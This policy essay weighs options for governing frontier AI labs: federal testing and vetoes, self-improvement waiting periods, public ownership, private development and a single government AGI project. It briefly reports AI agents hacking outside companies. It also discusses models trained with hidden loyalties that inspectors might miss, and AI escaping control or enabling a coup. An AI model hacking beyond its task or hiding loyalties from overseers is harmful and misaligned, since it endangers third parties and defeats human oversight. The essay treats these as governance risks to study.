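Cheng and Katzke have been right so far about the direction of events, but the government has not used the levers in ascending order. The federal reporting requirement lapsed in January 2025. In June 2026, while federal testing was still voluntary, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) recounts. By October the administration had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, calls a de facto licensing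 system, but it had not published the text, so outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered. The government thus turned to something close to a veto before it had a general right to see what the labs were doing, and officials need that information to use a veto well.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed that CAISI test every frontier model but block none, in a blueprint for federal law called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt nationally what California, New York and Illinois have worked out in their frontier AI laws, an approach it calls reverse federalism. Labs would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety policies, protect unreleased weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

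Suppose, under these rules, CAISI found that Larkfield's new model could help an amateur make nerve gas, and recommended a delay. Larkfield could release the model the next day, as long as it published the findings and explained its response. It would risk lawsuits and a scandal, but no official could stop it. Federal agencies would refuse to use models that had skipped a recognized evaluation, but Larkfield's model would have been evaluated. OpenAI writes that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, yet it leaves the decision to release such a model to the developer.

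OpenAI has reason to be cautious. CAISI would be taking on a hard new job, and an inexperienced agency with a veto might block useful models it did not understand. But OpenAI would start mandatory testing only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it proposes no date for this. A more useful proposal in the blueprint is for outside assessors, certified by CAISI, to periodically examine highly capable models in use inside the labs and measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. These checks could happen before any launch.

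Amodei would give the state more power. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government stop or discourage releases that could well lead to a catastrophe, though it also warned against heavy-handed powers. On November 30, Amodei proposed principles that would let regulators block a model's training or internal use as well as its release if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Independent evaluators would also work inside each lab with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside banks.

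His speed limit on self-improvement is the most novel part. After a lab finished a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to develop the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt. If Larkfield finished such a model on March 1, a 90-day rule would keep it from using the model that way until May 30. Four rounds of self-improvement, the loop that drives an intelligence explosion, would then include 360 days of waiting, however fast the AI worked. A lab might evade the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "much more capable", so the rule's effectiveness would depend heavily on how regulators measured capability.

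Amodei also wants an agency such as CAISI to set capability thresholds and block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed values for the thresholds.

Anthropic has begun its own voluntary waiting period, which Scripps News reports lasts only 14 days. The shorter wait fits Amodei's argument for legislation, since a lab that waited 90 days alone would give its rivals that much time to catch up.

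The two companies also disagree about state regulation. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, while OpenAI wants a single national standard for frontier risks. Amodei does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits, and OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's statement of November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman propose that labs should have to show they have enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would first ask whether people can still monitor the model. A lab can calculate perplexity without designing a new test for every skill, but the score depends on the text used and does not directly measure whether a model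 can, for example, hack into a bank. Altman and Brockman write of common standards among developers but name no regulator, law or veto.

Even Amodei's version might be weaker than it looks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but worries that an unwilling company could easily game them. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework to satisfy California's law and a separate policy of its own. He also thinks the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If labs restrict even the evaluators they invited, regulators would need legal powers to get better access.

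### Whether the rules would protect the leading labs

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules that only they can afford to follow. When Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

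Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own benefit. His main reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier companies. In July he proposed mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model from any country, with a full exemption for less capable models from startups and universities, according to The Next Web (2026). He has also rejected what he calls protectionist bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He wrote on Anthropic's site that such bans would not address his most serious national security concerns.

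The exemption answers only part of the charge, because a challenger would come under the rules just as it grew into a serious rival. If audits and secure buildings cost every frontier lab $500 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford them, but a newcomer with $1 billion in revenue would have to spend half of it on compliance.

The waiting period, by contrast, would hurt the leading lab most, because the lab with the best model gains most from using it for research, and its competitors could catch up while it waited. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would not propose this. Anthropic also kept supporting a government power to block unsafe models after the June order had hit its own products, according to its statement quoted in thezvi's *american government takes down claude*. The charge of self-interest therefore seems fairer against the costly compliance rules than against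 Amodei's proposals as a whole.

Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded on November 30 by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still considers a pause or halt neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely.

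### Public ownership

The case for public ownership rests mainly on fairness and democracy. Its supporters want the public to share the gains from AI and to have a say in how companies use it. Sanders has proposed that the public own 50 percent of the AI companies. In June, Trump spoke more vaguely of a "partnership", and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund to spread the gains. Writing in the news outlet Zeteo in October 2026, Spencer Ackerman went furthest and called for full nationalization.

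The larger stakes would be extremely expensive to buy. At valuations of $1.3 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI, half of each company would cost nearly $1.3 trillion in total. That is about ten times what the Manhattan Project cost in its peak year, scaled to today's economy. A government that wanted half of the industry would probably have to take the shares, for example through a tax paid in stock.

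Even a large stake may give the state no control. Suppose Larkfield is worth $200 billion, a public fund owns half of it in non-voting shares, and the founders hold all the votes. The fund receives $4 billion of the $8 billion Larkfield pays in dividends. Then CAISI warns that Larkfield's next model could help criminals shut down power grids, but the founders vote to release it anyway. If the launch raises Larkfield's value to $250 billion, the public's stake gains $25 billion from a release the state's own experts opposed. With a golden share worth one dollar, the state could have blocked the release, though the share would have earned nothing.

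Voting shares would change this. With a clear majority of the votes, the state could choose the board and stop the launch, though exactly half might produce only a deadlock. But public ownership could still be undemocratic. If the president appointed the directors and the lab's work was secret, voters might know less about it than they do now. Ackerman distrusts the security state, so he would need rules to keep a publicly owned lab out of its hands.

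Sharing the gains from AI therefore does not necessarily make it safer. A wealth fund could be a good way to reduce inequality, but it would do almost nothing about a dangerous model. Sanders evidently does not rely on ownership alone, since he also wants to ban superintelligence.

### Whether gradual control is fast enough

The main worry about control by degrees is that AI could move faster than officials do. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

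Officials can act fast against a model that runs on a company's own servers. On June 12, 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Fable 5 had been on general release for only days.

The order was poorly targeted, however. It did not cover OpenAI's leading models, although these had shown comparable capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that the only jailbreaks it had seen were harmless or minor. Cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the order because they thought it could help America's adversaries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions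 on Anthropic AI models* (2026). Axios pointed out that the government had the power to stop a model but no clear answer about who should decide, or on what evidence. An agreed procedure would probably have improved the decision, even if it had taken a few days longer.

A crisis inside a lab would be harder to handle. If Larkfield's AI began to improve itself rapidly before any release, a release veto would be useless. The state would need evaluators in the building and the legal power to halt training, so that an agency could order a halt the day after an evaluator raised the alarm. Without these, Congress might have to pass a law first. By the start of December, Congress had not granted the blocking power Amodei requested in June. In those months, OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies and its Astra model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

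This is a serious problem for the process that Cheng and Katzke describe, in which the government adds each lever when events seem to require it. In a fast crisis, the need would become clear too late. Supporters of gradual control would do better to have Congress grant the strong powers early, with clear conditions that limit their use to when they are necessary. Amodei's waiting period would help too, because it slows the labs instead of relying on officials to act faster.

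A government-led project might not be quicker. Merging several labs and moving their researchers to a secure site would take many months, so in a crisis lasting weeks, existing powers over separate labs would be more useful than a plan to combine them. Aschenbrenner's project would have the advantage only if the government had already set it up.

Foreign competition is the harder objection. American waiting periods would not bind China, and Amodei relies partly on chip export controls to keep it behind. Suppose on day 60 of a 90-day wait, the agency in charge learns that Chinese spies have copied Larkfield's newest model. If the agency extends the wait, China may use the model to pull ahead. If the agency ends the wait early, Larkfield will start using the model to build the next one before its evaluators trust it to do so.

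## The case for leaving development in private hands

Adam Thierer thinks the government should not take control of the labs, whether outright or gradually. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he treats state ownership as "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships as "soft" nationalization. He rejects both because they would let officials make decisions that he thinks are better left to competition.

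### Capture and political pressure

Thierer begins by observing that every major technology attracts calls for central control. AI attracted them after ChatGPT appeared, and again when Anthropic judged Mythos too powerful for immediate public release. This pattern alone proves little, since some past calls were right, such as those for government control of plutonium. His evidence about how officials use control once they have it is more useful.

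One of Thierer's examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the routes and prices of American airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the board, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers. Thierer expects officials with a stake in AI to protect the labs they already know. The labs would then put more effort into pleasing officials, and new competitors would struggle. He points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago.

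The airline example does not fully support Thierer's argument. The government stopped setting fares and routes, but it still certifies aircraft and pilots, and airlines compete fiercely under those rules. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) similarly argues that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. He was replying to David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, who had compared Amodei's proposals to the office that issues driver's licenses. The danger of capture is therefore a strong argument against the state owning labs or choosing among them, but a weaker one against safety tests for every frontier model.

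Thierer's evidence about political misuse is more recent. The Trump administration acquired equity stakes or golden shares in a dozen companies within about a year. The government obtained a special stake in U.S. Steel to settle national security concerns about a Japanese takeover, but the administration soon used the resulting veto to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A golden share in an AI lab could also be used for purposes other than the one that justified it.

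Controlling AI also partly means controlling speech. Thierer says Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. An official with similar power over the hypothetical Larkfield could press it to change how its model answers questions about the war, and most users would never notice. Libertarians suspect both parties of this, and Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) describes the June order against Anthropic as looking like political payback.

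Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that after the Democrats won Congress in November, Sacks predicted they would create a federal AI department and withhold approval from models until labs dealt with "disinformation". He was guessing at his opponents' motives. The same article reports that a bipartisan Senate bill would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Court review would help Larkfield against a formal order, but less against a quiet request from an official whose approval it will need again next year.

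### What investors and researchers would do

Thierer argues that government direction would also reduce private investment, which he credits with much of America's lead. Suppose, for example, that Larkfield plans to spend $10 billion on a new model and expects $15 billion of sales, spread evenly over the year before rivals catch up, for a profit of $5 billion. If regulators hold the model for three months while rivals keep working, Larkfield loses a quarter of the sales and its profit falls to $1.25 billion. If investors also see a one in ten chance that regulators will block the model completely, the expected profit falls to about $0.1 billion. Investors would probably tell Larkfield to train a smaller model.

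Fear of seizure lowers a company's share price, so it has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount of money. Suppose Larkfield is worth $200 billion, and investors then expect a 20 percent chance that the state will take it and pay half its value. The company is now worth about $180 billion, and to raise $20 billion it has to sell 11 percent of its shares instead of 10, a fairly small difference. If investors instead expect a 60 percent chance of seizure without compensation, the company is worth $80 billion and has to sell a quarter of its shares to raise the same amount. The effect on fundraising therefore depends heavily on whether the state would pay, and how much.

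Hiring would suffer too, because labs pay researchers partly in shares. With a 20 percent risk of seizure at half price, a $10 million share award is worth $9 million on average, and a cautious researcher might prefer a slightly smaller cash offer. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* argues that what a handful of people know can separate a leading lab from an average one. Larkfield could thus lose its position if 20 of its 2,000 employees left. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* warns that top researchers might move abroad. Many would struggle to get as much computing power there, so they seem more likely to join another American company or retire.

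The events of June 2026 partly test the case for private development, since the government forced Anthropic to suspend two models and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish" for investors and expected lower valuations for the labs, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could recur and harm its standing with employees and investors, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. It also listed visa decisions affecting its staff and selective enforcement of rules among its political risks, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

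Investors read these warnings and still bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock in November, so a suspension that the government lifted within weeks evidently did not scare them away. Their purchases are weaker evidence of how they would react to seizure, which most of them probably thought unlikely. Some investors would welcome firm rules. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." If he is typical, unpredictable officials worry investors more than regulation does, and a published procedure for blocking models might harm the labs less than the improvised orders of June.

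### Competition and caution

The competition that Thierer praises also gives labs a reason to hurry. If Larkfield spends three extra months on safety tests, it loses a quarter of its sales, just as it would if a regulator imposed the delay, but its rivals lose nothing. The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* warns that the longer officials remain undecided, the more likely companies are to race ahead without common guardrails. It quotes Amodei's argument that regulating all American frontier companies would cover even those unwilling to slow down voluntarily.

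Anthropic's prospectus supports this objection. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also concludes that Anthropic will not act alone on most of its plan for pacing AI development. The company's delay in November was a partial exception. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so its prospectus is probably a better guide to its plans than its essays on safety.

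Defenders of private development can reply that careless companies lose customers. A bank would drop Larkfield if Larkfield's agents broke into the bank's accounts. But much of the harm from AI would fall on non-customers, such as the outside companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July. Thierer has to rely on the law to protect them.

### Whether existing law is enough

Thierer spends only one sentence on the alternative to state control, recommending broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations. Jennifer Huddleston and Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who share his outlook, argue that policy should not start by presuming that a new technology needs new government control (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). On this view, a criminal who empties bank accounts with Larkfield's model commits the same crime as one who writes the code himself, and victims can sue Larkfield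 if it was negligent. The threat of lawsuits makes the company careful, and no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous.

This works well for ordinary harms such as fraud, but badly for very large ones. If a Larkfield model causes $500 billion of damage, the victims cannot recover more than the $200 billion the company is worth, so Larkfield has too little reason to prevent the disaster. Prosecutors also cannot easily punish a hacker in a hostile country. And American hacking law mostly covers intentional break-ins, but it is unclear whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks in without being told to.

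According to Lawfare, the Trump administration once favored limited intervention until there was evidence that existing law could not cope, but that period seemed to be over. The test was reasonable, but it required officials to notice the evidence in time, and the July attacks look like part of that evidence.

### Sacks's charge against the labs

Sacks opposes nationalization as firmly as Thierer does, but he blames the labs for making it popular. On June 5, 2026, he wrote that AI chief executives had damaged public trust by predicting massive job losses. He said he could "almost support" Bernie Sanders's plan for public ownership as a "stupidity tax" on them (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He stopped short of backing it because he fears a "central government AI" that could watch Americans and make benefits depend on approved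 behavior.

Eight days later, he applied a similar argument to weapons. In a post copied in *anthropic 13 june 2026* (2026), he said that Anthropic had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for it to be regulated. He suggested that a company that describes its product as a cyberweapon can hardly complain when the government treats it as one. In September he challenged the labs' claim that they needed government approval before slowing down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

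Sacks is right that warning of catastrophe while building faster invites a government takeover. Voters who believe the warnings will ask why private companies own something so dangerous. But his argument about the warnings' political effect doesn't settle whether they are true. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that the hacking danger is real, and if labs kept quiet about it, officials would know even less than they do. The answer to his challenge about slowing down is that one lab can slow alone, but an agreement among rivals to slow together could violate antitrust law.

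In June, Sacks defended the order against Anthropic a day after it was issued, but by the end of the month he was warning that restrictions on American models put the country's strategy at risk.

### The fear of coming second

The administration's main reason for leaving the labs alone is concern that China will get ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI in June, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’* reports that when Trump was asked in September whether AI itself worried him, he said it did not, but that the country would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win. He put the American lead at about a year.

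If he is right about the lead, the country has time for some caution. One 90-day wait of the kind Amodei proposes would use up about a quarter of the lead. Four would use up nearly all of it if China did not also wait. The administration's argument is therefore weak against an occasional delay and much stronger against a permanent system of waiting periods. The lead may also be smaller in the areas that matter most. Axios reported in June that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones in two cybersecurity evaluations.

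Critics doubt that China would race toward the same danger. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, note that Chinese planning documents stress applying AI quickly, and that China has no interest in a model that could destroy humanity. They add that the administration has approved sales of advanced chips to China, which fits poorly with the claim that losing the race is the worst risk. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) argues that an unregulated American industry is the greater threat to security, and that slowing it would slow China too. This last claim is plausible to the extent that Chinese labs copy American work.

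### Whether a company could overpower the state

While Thierer worries about a government controlling the most powerful AI, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries about a company controlling it. She begins by noting that people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI. Software developers already use it to find flaws before hackers do, and she expects every military to depend on it eventually. This dependence is tolerable while several labs have similar models, because a government that distrusts one model can use another to check it.

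An intelligence explosion could remove the protection that rival AI systems provide against one another. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to do research ten times as fast as people can. In those three months, the lab would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. Its rival will speed up later, but by then the leading lab's AI may be too strong for any other system to resist. Cotra writes that people might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

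The company could use this position to sell its AI to the police and the military while secretly training it to obey the chief executive. Double agents would then in effect run the government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and have it develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra says much depends on how fast AI improves, because rivals will have time to catch up if progress is gradual.

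She does not conclude that the state should own the labs. Keeping several companies evenly matched would help, but a closer race leaves each with less time for safety, and nobody can control exactly how close the race is. She prefers two rules. The first would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls against secret changes. An outside body would check compliance with both.

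The first rule has a serious drawback, because a model with Astra's hacking abilities might be safe enough in a lab but dangerous if any paying customer could use it. Selling it only to the government and a few vetted rivals would preserve much of the benefit with less risk. The second rule seems more promising, although inspectors would have to detect a hidden loyalty that the company had strong reasons to conceal. Both rules leave the labs in private hands but require far more intrusion than Thierer would accept.

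### What depends on AGI being distant

If AGI is decades away, most of Thierer's case holds. Courts and legislators can respond to harms as they appear, new companies can challenge the leaders, and regulatory capture has time to do great damage.

If AGI is two or three years away, the argument about new competitors is much weaker, because a company founded in 2027 would hardly have time to matter. Existing law is also a poor safeguard, because a lawsuit can take longer than the whole period of danger. The argument about investment is weaker for the richest labs. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of it, so it could build its next model even if frightened investors stopped investing. Resignations by frightened researchers might still stop that model, because researchers can leave within weeks.

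The danger of political misuse grows as AGI approaches, because officials who controlled it could do much more than keep a steel plant open. The race with China also matters more if a short lead could be decisive, but anyone who makes that argument accepts most of Cotra's premise. The Conversation quotes Trump as writing in September, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Under his policy, the winner would be a private company.

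## The case against a single AGI project

Some opponents of a government-led project share most of Aschenbrenner's beliefs about the technology. They think AGI could arrive soon and give enormous power to whoever controls it, so they don't want a single project to hold all of that power. They worry about what the project's leaders could do to Americans and how China would react.

### Fewer people who can refuse

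In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought compares a merged Western effort with several competing ones. It guesses that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this guess is very uncertain.

A merger would remove the competing labs, whose researchers have the skill to spot misconduct at another lab and a reason to expose it. It would probably also leave the public with weaker AI, because a project without competitors would face little pressure to sell its best systems. And a single project would work more closely with the White House than five separate labs could, if only because the president has limited time.

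These changes could make a coup easier. A coup has usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn others. If AI systems did most of their work, a small group might need only the AI's obedience. The group could secure that obedience openly, by ordering the project to build systems that obey the president, or secretly, by training hidden loyalties into the AI systems. Forethought thinks hidden loyalties would be harder to detect in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose them.

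Suppose someone inside the hypothetical Larkfield hides such a loyalty in a model, and any one team of outside experts has a 40 percent chance of finding it. Three teams from competing labs, working independently, would together have a 78 percent chance of finding it. If the labs merged and only one team remained, the chance would fall to 40 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, since experts who use the same methods tend to miss the same things, and competing labs seldom inspect each other's models this closely.

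Secrecy would weaken the remaining checks. Courts cannot rule on a program if nobody knows enough about it to sue, and members of Congress cannot refuse to fund a program they have never heard of. Anthropic has to tell its investors about serious risks to its business, but a classified project would have no such duty.

Aschenbrenner answers that constitutional checks have restrained American governments with powerful armies for more than two centuries. This is a good reply to the claim that a government will always abuse a powerful weapon. But those armies consisted of people who could refuse orders, so this history is only weak evidence that the same checks would restrain a president with superintelligence.

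### Safeguards inside a single project

Better design might make up for some of the lost checks. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how it could do so with less risk. She recommends that the project's managers keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI arrives, including how to use an advantage over other countries without provoking a war.

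She then proposes seven safety features, beginning with a reporting system. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders regularly, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. They would also report each time effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more chips, grew by a set factor. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

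Her pause protocols would let even junior technical staff stop a training run, much as any Toyota assembly worker can stop the production line. A pause of more than an hour would need senior approval. The team would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training, before using a model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. At each checkpoint, it would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

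A board of civilian technical experts would judge these safety cases, and a supermajority would have to agree before work continued. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. Auditors would check whether staff followed the rules, while a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. That team would have no part in managing the risks, because she worries that the value judgments involved in deciding which risks to accept, along with rivalry between countries, could distort the estimates.

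The last three features concern the longer term. A geopolitics division would follow rivals' progress and write plans for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of the weights or an attempted coup inside the project. One of the energy department's national laboratories would develop ways to verify a treaty limiting AI. A plan for automated research would limit how much authority AIs doing research receive and how much they may speed up the work. She warns that if AI made research 30 times as fast, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.

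These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they would do little to stop a president from misusing the project. Hastings-Woodhouse places the concentration of power outside the scope of her work. Her board would judge whether a system was technically safe and, as far as possible, leave its strategic uses to others. If the board approved a model for intelligence analysis and the president then wanted to use it to track his opponents, the board would have little authority to object. Her plan for responding to a coup inside the project may require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but the president would command the military.

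Forethought suggests some rules that would limit the project's power more directly. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying, political advertising or investing in media companies. Yet Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to strong enough, and it asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the rules. The government could also repeal them, which would be easier than recreating the competitors it had already absorbed.

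How much the risk of dictatorship should count against a single project depends partly on how dangerous AI is in other ways. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 percent. Suppose a single project would cut that chance by a fifth, because it had more time for safety work, but would add four percentage points to the chance of a dictatorship. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent to begin with, the project lowers it by only two points, less than the added risk of dictatorship. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent would expect a ten-point reduction, and might reasonably support the project if the two outcomes seem equally bad.

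### How a race could defeat its purpose

Even a project with perfect safeguards at home could provoke a dangerous reaction abroad. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that would justify a race to superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take these assumptions from supporters of the race and work out what else follows from them, without trying to show that they are true.

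The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Its military power would have to jump suddenly, because gradual improvement would give rivals time to build their own systems. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since China would not be at America's mercy while it could still destroy American cities. The case also assumes that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive. If China's leaders did not see the importance of superintelligence, they would have no reason to race for it.

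The same assumptions give China a reason to attack before the Americans finish. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, an American project threatens China's survival. A full nuclear attack would invite China's own destruction, but its leaders might think they could keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centers and chip plants.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might race without this danger. China might not realize what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that it does. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the United States could easily lose.

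Even if the United States avoided a war, it would still have to control the superintelligence it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they point out that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the country that made it. The military argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, and that is when control is, in theory, hardest. Competition would make control harder still by pushing the builders to finish before their safety work was ready.

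Even if the builders kept control of the AGI, a few people would command a system more powerful than any army, developed quickly and in secret. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend. To win, the country would have to avoid war, loss of control and tyranny in turn. If it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 51 percent.

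Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma. Even a country that raced alone would face all these dangers, so each would prefer that neither raced and would race only if it expected the other to. Supporters of a race might answer that it is better to take these risks than to let China win. That would be true in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The invented scores below show the difference between the two dilemmas from the American side, with 4 as the best outcome.

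| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 4 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| Only China races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores one point more than restraint whatever China does. In the trust dilemma, the better choice depends on what China does. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint scores 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and racing scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better if *p* is more than one half. If racing alone were worth 3.5 instead of 3, *p* would have to be more than two thirds, so the two countries need more trust when racing alone is more rewarding. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

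Trust between the United States and China would require a way to check that neither was cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that such checks could work because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links to the rest of the economy. This seems the weakest step in their argument. The frontier labs sell their most capable models to thousands of businesses, and the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Inspectors can measure how far a nuclear plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they would find no physical trace of a forbidden computation at a data center. A government project on its own site would fit Katzke and Futerman's description better than today's labs do.

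Their argument also applies only to people who accept its assumptions. A government that wants to stay ahead in AI, without expecting a decisive weapon, can avoid the trap, and Katzke and Futerman agree that a general lead does not require a race to superintelligence. But companies pursuing a general lead might reach superintelligence anyway, and China might not believe that Washington's aims were so modest.

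War remains a danger even if the military advantage of superintelligence is in doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, the main reason to race disappears. But they share Karl Mueller's worry that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still lead to war.

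### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might hold both countries back without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, and great powers can already carry it out, for example through cyberattacks. A government that tried to dominate its rivals with superintelligence should therefore expect them to disable the project, which might deter it from trying.

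Suppose the United States merges its labs, and Chinese hackers secretly corrupt a training run. The Americans lose four months of work and learn that China could do it again. They might then accept limits on the project, or they might retaliate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and that careful management could keep the standoff from escalating.

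*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats deterrence as a promising strategy but raises several problems with it. Sabotage might delay the most advanced systems, but it is unlikely to stop AI progress permanently and could lead to a wider war. And if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A government-led project would probably make the last problem worse. Aschenbrenner wants a site that foreign spies cannot penetrate, and the better the government protected it, the sooner China would run out of ways to interfere short of bombing it.

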